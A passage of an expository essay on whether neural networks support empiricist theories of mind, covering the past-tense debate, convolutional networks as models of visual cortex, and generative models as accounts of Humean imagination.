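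Pinker and Prince thought the deepest problem was that the model had no way to represent "any verb stem". A symbolic rule adds the ending to any stem. The network's weights tie the ending to the sounds of particular verbs, so it may give a poor answer, or none, for an unusual new verb. They counted 24 failures among the 72 new regular verbs, including "membled" for "mailed" and no clear answer for "jump". Their count treats a verb as a failure if any wrong form was strong, even when the correct one was too. A more generous count gives 12 failures. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that the children in Berko's study gave the regular form for only 51% of her invented verbs, but adults have no trouble forming the past tense of "jump".

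The best-known criticism was that the training schedule had produced the "goed" stage. Regular verbs made up 20% of the first training set and 80% of the second, and the errors started exactly when the set changed. Rumelhart and McClelland had justified the change by pointing to the rapid growth of children's vocabularies. Pinker and Prince checked this against records of four children's speech and found that about half of the verbs were regular at every stage, with no jump before the errors began. Adults speaking to three of these children used irregular verbs at least two and a half times as often as regular ones. The children also said "feet" before "foots", although irregular plurals are rare from the start. Pinker and Prince suggested that the errors begin when a child works out which past tense belongs to which verb, a step the model skipped because the researchers supplied the pairs.

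They also sketched a system of explicit rules in which each rule gains strength with every verb that fits it. Such a system could also go through a stage of producing errors like "goed", so the errors alone don't show which kind of mechanism children have.

### Later models

Many of these faults were specific to one early network. In 1993, Plunkett and Marchman replied to the charge about the training schedule with a network that had an extra layer of units between input and output. They enlarged its vocabulary gradually, and it still moved from learning verbs one by one to treating them systematically. Marcus objected in 1995 that the errors again began when the modellers changed the training procedure. According to Jackson, Constandse and Cottrell, an earlier network by Plunkett and Marchman had shown the dip and recovery but never fully mastered the past tense.

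The two sides also disagreed about adults. McClelland and Patterson argued in 2002 against the view that the rule applies in the same way to every stem, whatever its sound, meaning or frequency. On that view, people should produce common irregular forms faster than rare ones, because they retrieve irregular forms from memory, but frequency should make little difference to regular forms. Experiments with fluent English speakers found roughly this pattern. But Ellis and Schmidt, in *Rules or Associations in the Acquisition of Morphology*, taught adults an artificial language and found that frequency affected regular forms too, early in learning. If frequency stops affecting regular forms only after long practice, a single learning process could explain both results.

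Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell returned to the problem in 2018 with a modern network that reads and writes words one sound at a time, which removes the need for groups of three. It learned nearly all of the roughly 4,000 verbs they trained it on, and gave the right past tense for nearly all the regular verbs they had held back. During training, it switched back and forth between correct and "-ed" forms of some irregular verbs, although the training schedule never changed. The network also seemed to match people's judgments of invented verbs, but Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater showed in 2019 that this match varied widely between copies that differed only in their random starting weights. The pooled answers of many copies still fitted the human data less well than an older rule-based model did.

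Networks can learn the past tense, but it is less clear that they learn it as people do. A 2025 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues suggests that language models may not be using rules either. They gave GPT-J invented adjectives to turn into nouns with "-ness" or "-ity". Where English usage varies between the two endings, comparison with similar known words predicted the model's choices much better than rules did. The frequency of individual words affected even its regular forms, contrary to what the rule theory predicts for people. In *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents*, Seidenberg and Plaut (2014) think it unclear who won the debate, but note that the influence of statistical patterns on language learning is now a central research topic.

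### Infants and abstract patterns

In 1999 Marcus and three colleagues tested whether infants can learn a pattern that does not depend on particular sounds. For two minutes, seven-month-olds heard three-syllable sequences with either an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga", or an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". The researchers then played sequences of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and measured how long the infants looked towards a flashing light beside the speaker. Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer when the pattern was unfamiliar, averaging about nine seconds instead of six. A second experiment ruled out the possibility that infants were relying on the phonetic features of the syllables. A third compared AAB with ABB, so that infants couldn't succeed just by noticing whether a syllable came twice in a row.

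Marcus concluded that infants learn rules with variables, such as "the third item is the same as the first". In a network with one input unit per syllable, training on "ga" and "ti" leaves the weights from the units for "wo" and "fe" unchanged, so nothing it learns can carry over to those syllables. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman replied with a network they had first trained to judge whether two syllables were the same, and it did generalise to new ones. Marcus answered that the training signal now contained the rule, since something outside the network had to recognise sameness to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a similar exchange over a network by Thomas Shultz and Alan Bale, whose critics denied that it had really learned the grammar. Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2023) represented each item by a random pattern across many units instead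 of by a unit of its own. Their networks learned to recognise sameness from examples and applied it to new items.

The experiment is good evidence that infants detect abstract patterns, but it doesn't show that this ability is specific to language. In 2007 Jenny Saffran and colleagues found that seven-month-olds could learn such patterns from pictures of dogs. If infants have an innate ability to use variables, and it works on both syllables and pictures of dogs, an origin empiricist can count it as a faculty. The finding is a greater problem for the view that learning consists only of forming links between particular items.

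### Three ways to be innate

*Rethinking Innateness* (Elman et al., 1996) argued that these disputes had mixed up three ways something can be innate. Innate representations are contents that the brain's detailed pattern of connections encodes before learning. In a network, this would mean setting the weights in advance to encode some grammar. Innate architecture includes the types of units, the way they learn, the number of layers and the routes between regions. Innate timing determines when each part of the system develops.

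The book accepted a great deal of innate architecture and timing but argued that innate representations are rare in the cortex, at least for higher thought. Part of the evidence came from experiments that surgically redirected signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to a region that normally processes sound. The region developed many of the response properties of visual cortex, which suggests that its usual role depends heavily on its input.

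Elman's own work illustrates how timing could matter. He trained a network to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial grammar, such as "Any man that chases dogs that chase cats runs", where "runs" must agree with the distant noun "man". In 1993 he reported that the network failed when it was trained on the full range of sentences from the start, but succeeded if its memory was short at first and grew during training. A child's limited memory might therefore help the child learn grammar. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut later found that similar networks could learn without this restriction, and sometimes learned better, which weakens this example.

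The three-way distinction does not settle the dispute between empiricists and nativists. By Laurence and Margolis's definition, an innate architecture that could learn only grammar would count in favour of nativism, even if it contained no concepts at first. This makes the 1986 model hard to classify. Its weights began at zero and its learning rule could apply to anything, but the researchers had chosen input units that described speech sounds.

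### What error correction supports

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild argues in *The New Associationism* that learning by error correction now underlies most of AI. His main examples are tasks that don't come with correct answers. For a language model, the next word of the text serves as the answer. For an image generator, engineers add noise to a picture and train the network to predict the noise, which they know because they added it. In chess, a win or loss comes too late to show which moves were good. A program can instead learn to predict how promising a position is, and use its later predictions to correct earlier ones. In each case, gradient descent can then make many small corrections.

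Associationists in psychology had long proposed that one gradual process of this kind explains learning in very different areas. Sutton objects that animals in nature do not get labelled examples: "Squirrels don't go to school." Rothschild agrees, but replies that animals may create their own corrections by predicting what comes next. Some neurons that release dopamine respond to the difference between expected and actual rewards, much as the chess method requires.

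His support for associationism has limits. The networks depend on architectures that the older associationists never imagined, and the way a trained model works through a problem may look nothing like conditioning. He also distinguishes associationism from empiricism, since an associative process could work on innately structured input, or with innate biases about number or agents. Success in AI undermines an old argument, which he traces from Plato's *Meno* to Fodor, that concepts must be innate because no learning process could produce them. It is much weaker evidence about how humans acquire concepts. Childers, Hvorecký and Majer (2023), in *Empiricism in the foundations of cognition*, also conclude that deep learning gives empiricists no strong encouragement.

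Buckner also denies that empiricism and associationism are the same, but he draws a different lesson. Locke, who introduced the phrase "association of ideas", used it mainly to explain irrational habits, such as that of a man who learned to dance in a room with an old trunk and could dance well only when a trunk was there. Locke explained general ideas by abstraction. Buckner concludes that an empiricist can appeal to active faculties that do more than link ideas. He thinks deep learning supports empiricism because architectures that resemble such faculties work on many subjects. Rothschild puts more weight on the learning process that these architectures share, and he doubts that the generality of either the process or the architectures shows how much specialised structure a child starts with.

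## How convolutional networks form categories from examples

The past-tense network of 1986 had one layer of adjustable weights, and its designers had already described every verb by its phonetic features. A convolutional network for photographs starts from brightness values, and its many layers turn them into edges, then corners, then parts of objects. Buckner thinks this kind of network solves Locke's problem of grouping triangles with different shapes.

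### Filters, rectification and pooling

A convolutional network repeats three operations. The first is convolution, which measures how well each small patch of the image matches a pattern. The pattern is a grid of weights called a filter:

z(i, j) = Σₘ Σₙ w(m, n) × x(i + m, j + n) + b

Here x is the brightness of a pixel, w is a weight in the filter, b is an adjustable constant, and z(i, j) is the strength of the match at position (i, j). The sums run over the rows and columns of the filter. For example, a filter with positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right gives a high value wherever a bright area is just to the left of a dark one.

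The network uses the same filter at every position, so it has far fewer weights to learn. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and connecting each to 10,000 units would take 100 million weights. A filter of three by three pixels needs only nine weights to cover the same image. Buckner cites a textbook calculation in which convolution makes edge detection roughly 60,000 times more efficient.

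The second operation, rectification, replaces negative values with zero, so weak matches have no effect on later layers. The third, max-pooling, keeps only the largest value in a small neighbourhood. If an edge moves within that neighbourhood, the pooled value stays the same.

The next layer applies new filters to these pooled values. It can detect a corner, for instance, as two edges that meet. Each further layer responds to a larger part of the image and a more complex pattern. A classifier then computes a weighted sum of the last layer's values for each category and chooses the category with the highest score. Gradient descent sets the weights of the filters and the classifier together, so nobody has to specify that edges or corners are useful.

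Pooling over neighbouring positions gives the network some tolerance for shifts in an object's position even before training. It has to learn most other kinds of tolerance from examples. For instance, it can learn to recognise a chair from different viewpoints by combining filters for the front and the back. *Deep Learning*, Buckner's introductory article, adds that the network's design has no special advantage when the lighting changes or one object hides part of another.

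The design came from research on the visual cortex of cats, in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described two types of cell in 1962. Simple cells responded to an edge at a particular orientation and position, while complex cells responded to an edge at a particular orientation over a range of positions. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell receives signals from several simple cells. In 1979 Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into a network called the Neocognitron, which alternated layers of filters with layers that averaged over nearby positions. It recognised handwritten digits well, but Fukushima had to wire part of it by hand. Gradient descent often failed in such deep networks because the error signals shrank or exploded as they passed back through the layers. Rectification reduced this problem, and with faster processors convolutional networks became widely successful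 after 2010.

### A worked example

A row of six pixels can show what the operations achieve. Let A be a bar two pixels wide, B the same bar further to the left, and C a single dot. The detector computes max(0, xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁ − 1) for each of the five pairs of neighbouring pixels. This is a convolution with two weights of 1 and a constant of −1, followed by rectification. The last step takes the maximum over all positions.

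| Input | Pixels | Detector values | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| B | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

One way to compare two inputs is to square the difference at each pixel and add up the squares. This gives a distance of 4 between A and B but only 1 between A and C, so by this measure the bar (A) is closer to the dot (C) than to a shifted copy of itself (B). The final values, however, are identical for A and B and different for C.

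Both steps are needed, because the detector finds the feature that matters and pooling removes the difference in position. With the detector alone, A is still closer to C (a squared distance of 1) than to B (2). Taking the maximum of the raw pixels gives 1 for all three inputs, so the bars can't be distinguished from the dot.

The result is also cruder than "a bar two pixels wide", because a row of six bright pixels would produce a 1 as well. A network would need more filters to tell short bars from long ones.

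### Untangling category manifolds

Neuroscientists describe the same process geometrically. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel. As a chair turns, moves or comes closer, its image traces out a curved surface in this space, called a manifold. James DiCarlo and David Cox argued in 2007 that object recognition is hard because the manifolds of different objects are tangled together. DiCarlo and two other colleagues later compared the tangled manifolds to sheets of paper crumpled into a ball. Each stage of visual processing flattens and separates the sheets a little, until a flat boundary can divide one category from another. The boundary has to be flat because the final classifier compares weighted sums.

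The six pixels can also illustrate tangling, but this takes a harder task than separating bars from dots, which only requires counting bright pixels. Suppose the task is to tell two bright pixels that touch from two that don't. No weighted sum of the pixels can do this. It would have to exceed some threshold t for every touching pair, so w₁ + w₂ > t and w₃ + w₄ > t, and the four weights would add up to more than 2t. But pixels 1 and 3 do not touch, and neither do pixels 2 and 4. So w₁ + w₃ and w₂ + w₄ must each be at most t, and the same four weights would add up to no more than 2t, which is a contradiction. The detector and the maximum solve the problem, giving 1 for every touching pair and 0 for every other pair.

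Buckner calls this kind of processing transformational abstraction and uses it to define abstraction as a matter of degree. For a given range of classification tasks, one format is more abstract than another if it is more tolerant of the nuisance variation that those tasks require a system to overcome. Abstractness therefore depends on the task, since an object's position is a nuisance for someone naming it but essential for someone reaching for it. Read literally, the definition would count a system that gave the same output for every image as highly abstract, because it would tolerate all variation. Buckner's description of the networks excludes such a system, since he says that their transformations also preserve and accentuate the features that matter to the task.

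Chairs were a good test of this account. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 1991 that no vision program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary images. Chairs were the hardest of the 20 object categories in a 2012 benchmark, but by 2018 several convolutional networks labelled 50–70% of them correctly. Networks have since improved greatly. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) tested hundreds of them on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand categories. They found that 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate.

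The labels on the training photographs show which images belong together but not what they have in common, so these networks did more than copy a human classification. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* points out that labels are also less important than they were, because some vision models now learn to classify real images without external supervision.

The method also works outside vision. DeepMind's AlphaGo received Go positions as symbols, and its convolutional networks recognised patterns of stones even when they were shifted or rotated. Without searching through future moves, it beat one of the strongest earlier Go programs in 85% of games. Buckner is less sure that the method extends to number and logical validity, because it isn't clear how convolution and pooling could cover every possible rearrangement of a set.

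### Locke's triangle as a region of a space

Berkeley ridiculed Locke's general idea of a triangle, which is supposed to be all kinds of triangle and none of them. Buckner answers that this idea could be a region in the transformed space. The region contains points for right-angled, equilateral and scalene triangles but has no angles or sides itself, so nobody could picture it as an ordinary triangle. Buckner suggests that a drawing of such a region might resemble Picasso's 1912 portrait of a bullfighting fan, a jumble of bullfighting motifs in roughly the right places.

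This removes the contradiction, because a collection can have members with incompatible properties without having those properties itself. But the set of all triangles is also such a collection, and it is not an idea in anyone's mind, so something more has to make the region an idea.

When a network receives a picture of a triangle, it produces one pattern of activity, which is a single point in a region. The rest of the region consists of patterns it would produce for other triangles. This resembles Hume's theory, in which the mind has one particular idea and is ready to recall others, at least as closely as it resembles Locke's. A follower of Locke could point to the classifier's score for "triangle", which is high for every kind of triangle. But that score has no parts corresponding to sides or corners, so it works more like a name than like Locke's general idea.

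Locke's use of "idea" creates another difficulty. He applied the word to whatever occupies a person's mind in thinking, and he argued against innate principles partly by claiming that nothing can be imprinted on the mind without the mind perceiving it. A region that belongs to unconscious processing does not meet this standard. If Locke's defenders drop the standard, they weaken his case against nativism, because innate ideas could then also exist unnoticed.

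The region and its classifier explain only how a system sorts new figures. A person with the idea of a triangle can also think of a triangle inside a circle, work out what follows from having three sides, and realise that an earlier judgment was wrong. In 2018, Buckner set out to explain only an individual's category representations. He left aside concepts in the logician Gottlob Frege's sense, which people share and can apply correctly or incorrectly. His account gives Locke a coherent way to group triangles that have no particular shape in common, but whether that amounts to thinking about triangles in general depends on abilities that a classifier lacks.

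### What the deep layers keep

Networks with many units leave out less than one might expect, even though max-pooling seems to leave out differences as Locke described. In the worked example, the final value no longer shows where the bar was.

Buckner cites a 2016 study by Ha Hong and colleagues, who showed macaques 5,760 images of 64 objects. The objects varied in position, size and pose, and appeared against unrelated backgrounds. The researchers recorded from two areas of the ventral stream, the series of brain areas that supports object recognition: V4, in the middle, and the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, at the end. Weighted sums of the responses in IT gave an object's position, size and pose more accurately than those in V4. In a network trained only to categorise objects, this information also became easier to extract in deeper layers.

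Buckner writes that a deep layer seems to contain more information about such details than one can recover from the raw image. Processing an image cannot add information about it, but it can make the information easier to extract. The system in the six-pixel example can keep both kinds of information if it replaces the single maximum over all five detector values with one maximum over the first two and another over the last three. A then gives (0, 1), B gives (1, 0) and C gives (0, 0). The sum shows whether there is a bar, and the difference shows which side it is on.

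This is closer to Locke's partial consideration than to subtraction. The system can use the category without using the position, but it retains the position, which helps if it later has to produce a particular example.

### Matching network layers to visual cortex

Such results show that the mechanism works, but showing that human and animal brains use it requires evidence from brains. The most influential evidence came from Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques looked at images of objects in eight categories. For each site, they found the weighted sum of a network's units that best matched the site's responses to some of the images, then tested how well it predicted the responses to the remaining images.

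Among thousands of small convolutional networks, those that categorised objects better also tended to better predict neural responses in inferior temporal cortex (IT). The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among networks selected for accuracy. A later network with four layers was more accurate, and the table shows how much of the explainable variation in each brain area its layers predicted.

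| Layer of the network | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 4% |
| Second | 48% | 21% |
| Third | 52% | 36% |
| Fourth | 33% | 48% |

The middle of the network best matched the middle of the ventral stream, and the top best matched the end, IT. The network predicted responses in IT nearly twice as well as any earlier model, although the researchers had chosen it for its accuracy at categorizing objects, not for its resemblance to a brain. The category of each object alone would have predicted just 15% of the variation in IT, so the network shared more with IT than a way of sorting objects into eight groups.

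It is less certain that network layers and brain areas follow the same order. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* reports that V4 usually matches a higher layer than V1, the first visual area of the cortex. But this order disappeared in an untrained network and for a few training tasks, such as finding edges, so it depends on what a network has learned. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on brain scans of people looking at pictures. These networks did not develop the expected hierarchy. A network can apparently predict activity in early and middle visual areas without the stages that Buckner's account describes.

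### When better classifiers stopped being better brain models

Engineers who make networks more accurate do not necessarily make them better models of biological vision. One early comparison found a correlation of 0.92 between a network's accuracy on ImageNet and how well it predicted activity in IT, though the relationship was already weaker among the best networks. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, compared 135 networks with new recordings from two monkeys and found that the relationship had reversed, with more accurate networks tending to predict the recordings less well. A network with 74.3% accuracy predicted them as well as one with 84.9%.

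Each monkey had seen only 14 images, and the recordings came from areas known to respond to faces, so this experiment alone would be weak evidence. But the researchers found the same decline in three data sets from Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. In 2025, Linsley and colleagues placed the turning point at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in IT. EVA-02, a 2023 network that classifies images more accurately than people, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019.

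The likely reason is that the networks now rely on different features from those people use. People playing an online game had marked the parts of each picture that they found most useful for recognising the object. The most accurate networks relied more on other things, including backgrounds and watermarks. The researchers then retrained six networks with an extra loss term that penalised them for relying on different parts of the picture than people did. These networks predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons better than any others.

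This partly supports Buckner, because it suggests that the problem lies mainly in the training rather than the type of network, so a similar architecture could still be a good model of the brain. But the improvement depended on people showing the networks where to look in about 200,000 pictures. Children get some help of this kind when adults point at things, but nothing so detailed. An empiricist has to explain how ordinary experience, or a general faculty such as attention, directs a child to the right features.

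### Bowers and colleagues' critique

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, doubt that even the earlier scores showed much resemblance. A digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical clock, although the two work in completely different ways. They argue that to find out whether two systems work alike, researchers have to change one feature of the images at a time and see whether both respond in the same way. Benchmarks such as Brain-Score instead average over many kinds of images.

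Their most striking evidence is an experiment by Marin Dujmović and colleagues, who added small patches of pixels to photographs so that each patch's position indicated the category. They trained a network that came to rely on the patches, then applied a common measure of similarity, which checks whether a network and a brain treat the same pairs of images as alike. With certain patch positions, this network matched macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT) as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did. The case is contrived, because the experimenters chose those positions to mirror the pattern of distances in IT. It proves that a network can score high while relying on very different features from those the brain uses, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks get their scores this way.

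Bowers and colleagues also found that Brain-Score assessed IT using limited data, from three monkeys and two very similar sets of images. One network scored 0.783 on one set of recordings from V1 and 0.245 on another. When images showed only the edges of objects, the agreement between the ten top-ranked models' mistakes and people's was only 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Several supporters of Brain-Score replied that the critics had produced no better model and had turned away from the public tests that could compare models. The critics had in fact named older models that explain many experiments on how people perceive shape. But those models cannot take a photograph as input, so the two sides disagree about what a model of vision has to do. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended deep networks as a general framework in which psychologists can study both human cognition as a whole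 and individual phenomena. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, agreed with the critics that networks use different strategies from people. They found that the problem grows with scale, but expected better data and learning algorithms to solve it.

Networks have also helped explain some experimental results. Psychologists had long disagreed about whether picking the odd one out of a set of pictures requires the medial temporal lobe, a region best known for its role in memory. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* describes how Tyler Bonnen and colleagues ran the pictures from earlier experiments through convolutional networks. People needed the region when a network's representations were not enough to identify the odd picture, but not when they were. This result is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score because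 it accounts for the effects of brain damage across experiments that had seemed to conflict.

The dispute remained open in 2026, although the evidence had improved. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares 162 models with recordings from 298 sites in IT, made while two macaques viewed 22,248 images. Some researchers who use networks also now expect accurate predictions to prove less. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* finds that networks trained only on brain scans rival the best networks trained on visual tasks, but it uses their predictive accuracy only as a first check. Predicting how a brain will change is a more demanding test. In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) report success in predicting changes in IT after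 monkeys learn about objects. This bears more directly on empiricism than a match between a trained network and a brain does, because it concerns how experience changes the brain.

### Simple and complex cells revisited

The brain may have no separate class of cells corresponding to a convolutional network's pooling units. The simplest mapping equates the network's filters with simple cells and its pooling units with complex cells. Hubel and Wiesel had inferred that these cells were wired differently because they responded differently, but in 2004 Nicholas Priebe and colleagues reported that the connections vary continuously rather than falling into two groups. The two kinds of response seem to result from a threshold, since a cell fires only when its voltage rises high enough. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* describes another possible origin. A network that learned to predict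 its next visual input developed a mixture of the two kinds of response similar to that in macaques.

Buckner knew of the 2004 finding and did not base his argument on the wiring. His generic mechanism only alternates linear steps that detect features with nonlinear steps that provide tolerance. This description is safer but much less specific, because it fits almost every neural network, including many of the shallow networks that Buckner contrasts with deep ones. Evidence for this general pattern in the brain is therefore weak evidence for convolution and pooling in particular. Linsley and colleagues also found that, among the more accurate networks, convolutional networks matched IT no better than vision transformers, which use learned attention instead.

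Buckner also limits what the shared mechanism has to explain. A large comparison in 2018 found that networks' performance predicted which objects people tend to confuse, but that monkeys' performance was a better predictor of how people did on individual images. Changes to an image that people barely notice can also make a network misclassify it. Buckner replies that he wants to explain how mammals in general sort natural images, and that a model at this level can ignore such details, just as a theory of grammar can ignore the mistakes people make when short of oxygen. The reply is reasonable if altered pixels merely disrupt a mechanism that networks share with people, as lack of oxygen disrupts a speaker's use of grammar. But the errors could also show that networks and people rely on different features, as the experiments with marked pictures suggest. To make his claim testable, Buckner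 would have to say in advance which differences in performance would count against a shared mechanism.

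## Generative networks as models of imagination

Generative networks produce new data resembling the examples they learned from. While a classifier assigns a picture of a chair to its category, a generative network can start from the category and produce new pictures of chairs, the step that Hume left to a "magical faculty".

### Running a classifier backwards

Buckner suggested in 2018 that a convolutional network could produce examples by running its transformations in reverse. Filtering is fairly easy to reverse, since a closely related operation spreads each value in a deep layer back over a patch of the image. Pooling is harder to reverse because it discards information, such as the position of the bar in the row of six pixels. Engineers compensate by adding assumptions about likely images, for example that neighbouring pixels have similar contrast, or by training extra layers to fill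 in the details.

Buckner's main example is a network that draws chairs, which Alexey Dosovitskiy, Jost Tobias Springenberg and Thomas Brox described in 2015. They did not reverse a classifier but trained a new network on pictures of about 800 computer-modelled chairs. It received the identity of a chair and a viewpoint, and had to produce the matching picture. Each chair had its own input unit, which was 1 for the requested chair and 0 for all others. After training, the researchers could blend chairs a and b by mixing their inputs:

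input = (1 − t)a + tb

Here t runs from 0 to 1. The network had never received a mixed input, but it generated plausible chairs partway between the two.

Mixing the pictures themselves would not have worked. Suppose one row of six pixels has a bar covering pixels 1 and 2, and another has a bar covering pixels 5 and 6. Averaging the pixels gives two half-bright bars (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). A system that represents each bar by its starting position can average 1 and 5 and draw a single bar starting at pixel 3 (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0). The format that helps classification by removing irrelevant differences thus also helps to produce new examples, which is why Buckner calls the two tasks "two sides of the same coin".

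The chair network shows how the examples in Hume's theory could include ones the thinker has never seen. But the researchers labeled every picture with its chair and viewpoint, which no one does for children, so the network did not have to discover that the same chair can look different from different angles.

### Generative adversarial networks

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a method in 2014 that needs no labels. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a picture. The discriminator D receives both real pictures x and generated ones, and estimates the probability that each is real. They train on the same quantity, which D tries to raise and G tries to lower:

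average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

The first term is high when D recognises real pictures, and the second is high when it recognises fakes. As D improves, G has to produce more convincing pictures. G then produces different examples from different random numbers.

Hume's theory needs examples that are both plausible and varied, and GANs are better at producing plausible examples than varied ones. Training often ends in "mode collapse", where the generator makes only a few kinds of picture. If it draws only convincing equilateral triangles, someone who thinks that all triangles have equal angles will never find a counterexample among them.

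### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which include OpenAI's DALL-E 2, learn to remove noise from pictures. They work in four steps:

1. The training program takes a captioned picture x₀ and adds random noise ε, giving x = x₀ + σε. The number σ sets the amount of noise.
2. The network receives x, σ and the caption, and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and ε.
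3. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and a user's caption. The network predicts the noise and the program removes part of it. They repeat this with smaller and smaller values of σ until a clean picture remains.
4. Many systems strengthen the effect of the caption by making one prediction with it and one without it, and then exaggerating the difference between the two.

An image generator's caption controls which examples appear, much as a general term in Hume's theory revives the custom of recalling certain things. However, Hume's thinker also has to find the example that matters to the argument. Testing a false generalization requires an exception, but a model that has learned how often things occur will mostly produce typical cases. If a user types "an obtuse triangle", the user has already chosen the exception for the model. Image generators therefore offer a better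 account of how a mind could produce an example than of how it knows which one to produce.

### The missing shade of blue

Hume's man who has seen every shade of blue but one seems an ideal case for generative networks. Imagining the missing shade is in one way easier than drawing a new chair, because averaging the pixel values of the two neighbouring shades gives roughly the right answer without any learned representation.

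It is less obvious why a generative network would fill the gap. A perfect discriminator would learn that the missing shade never occurs among real pictures, and would reject it. Diffusion models face a similar problem. Suppose the training data contain just two shades, coded as −1 and 1 and equally common. The best possible guess at the original shade, given a noisy value x, is

tanh(x/σ²)

When x is 0.5 and σ² is 1, the guess is 0.46, which lies between the two shades. When σ² falls to 0.1, the guess for the same x is above 0.999. So as the noise disappears, the process settles on one of the two known shades. A diffusion model that fitted its training data perfectly would only reproduce that data.

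Real networks produce new examples because they do not fit the data perfectly. They tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, which lets them fill gaps in their training data. Hume's man needs a similar tendency, as well as his memories of other blues, to imagine the missing shade. An origin empiricist can accept this, since the tendency is not specific to colour. But the tendency can't produce an entirely new kind of quality. No mixture of greys gives blue, and a network can output an unseen blue only because its designers gave every pixel a value for red, green and blue.

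### Fodor's charge against Hume

Fodor argued in his 2003 book *Hume Variations* that Hume had no right to rely on the imagination. *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination*, an essay by Buckner, lists four tasks that Fodor thought rational thought requires and empiricists cannot explain:

- producing examples of a category to reason with
- combining simple ideas into new ones, such as a unicorn
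- using simulated experience to make decisions in new situations
- telling causal relations between thoughts from relations of meaning

As an example of the last task, the thought of a dog may bring a cat to mind out of habit, but it leads to the thought of an animal because every dog is an animal. Hume recognised three principles of association: resemblance, closeness in space or time, and cause and effect. He agreed that they did not obviously explain such abilities, and assigned all four tasks to the imagination. Fodor approved of this admission but objected that Hume never explained how the imagination works.

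In *Imagination and the Prospects for Empiricist Artificial Intelligence*, a talk at the Berlin research centre Science of Intelligence, Buckner (2021) proposed to judge the dispute by looking at networks that seem to do some of the imagination's work. They include GANs, transformers and variational autoencoders, the last of which compress examples into a few numbers and learn to rebuild them. If a network can do what Hume expected of the imagination, the faculty need not be magic.

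Generative networks are a good answer to the complaint that Hume offered no mechanism, at least for the tasks they can perform. The main gap is that a network can draw dogs well without distinguishing between what follows from being a dog and what usually accompanies dogs.

### From "bell" to "food"

The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf raises two objections in *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*. The first is that GANs do not solve the problem Fodor had in mind. If someone has learned to associate bells with food, something must make them think of food after they think of a bell. The present thought of a bell contains no record of what followed earlier bells, so the imagination cannot find the connection by inspecting that thought. A GAN instead goes from the general idea of a bell to a picture of a particular bell.

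Weiskopf is right about GANs, but the problem isn't hard for neural networks in general, because they can store the history of an association in their weights. If food often follows bells, training can strengthen the connections from bells to food. The past-tense network of 1986 learned to produce "came" from "come" this way. Weiskopf notes that Fodor discussed a connectionist solution. An empiricist can adopt it, but then associative learning, not the imagination, solves the problem.

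Learned associations also affect what image generators draw. According to *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025), the prompt "a child and a book" often yields a picture of a child reading, which the prompt doesn't mention. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025) tested whether models could draw a result that the prompt implied but didn't state, such as spilled water after a glass falls over. Alibaba's Qwen-Image scored 18.2% on these items and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 63.3%. These models complete a single picture, whereas Hume's thinker moves from one thought to the next, so they only partly match the example of the bell and the food.

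### Can image models combine ideas?

Hume said he could imagine the New Jerusalem, with its golden pavement and ruby walls, though he had never seen such a city. Buckner's book ranks DALL-E and similar systems among the most impressive artificial examples of this ability to combine ideas into something new, because their pictures depend on how the words in a prompt fit together. Weiskopf objects that these systems often fail to combine ideas correctly.

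Some of his evidence concerns CLIP, which DALL-E 2 uses to relate text to pictures. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures to give each picture and its caption similar lists of numbers. In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022) showed CLIP computer-drawn shapes and had it choose among five descriptions. The table gives its accuracy on the combinations they reserved to test generalization.

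| What the picture shows | Example of a correct description | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One object | red cube | 92.4% |
| Two objects | red cube (next to a yellow sphere) | 31.4% |
| Two objects in a spatial relation | cylinder in front of cube | 0% |

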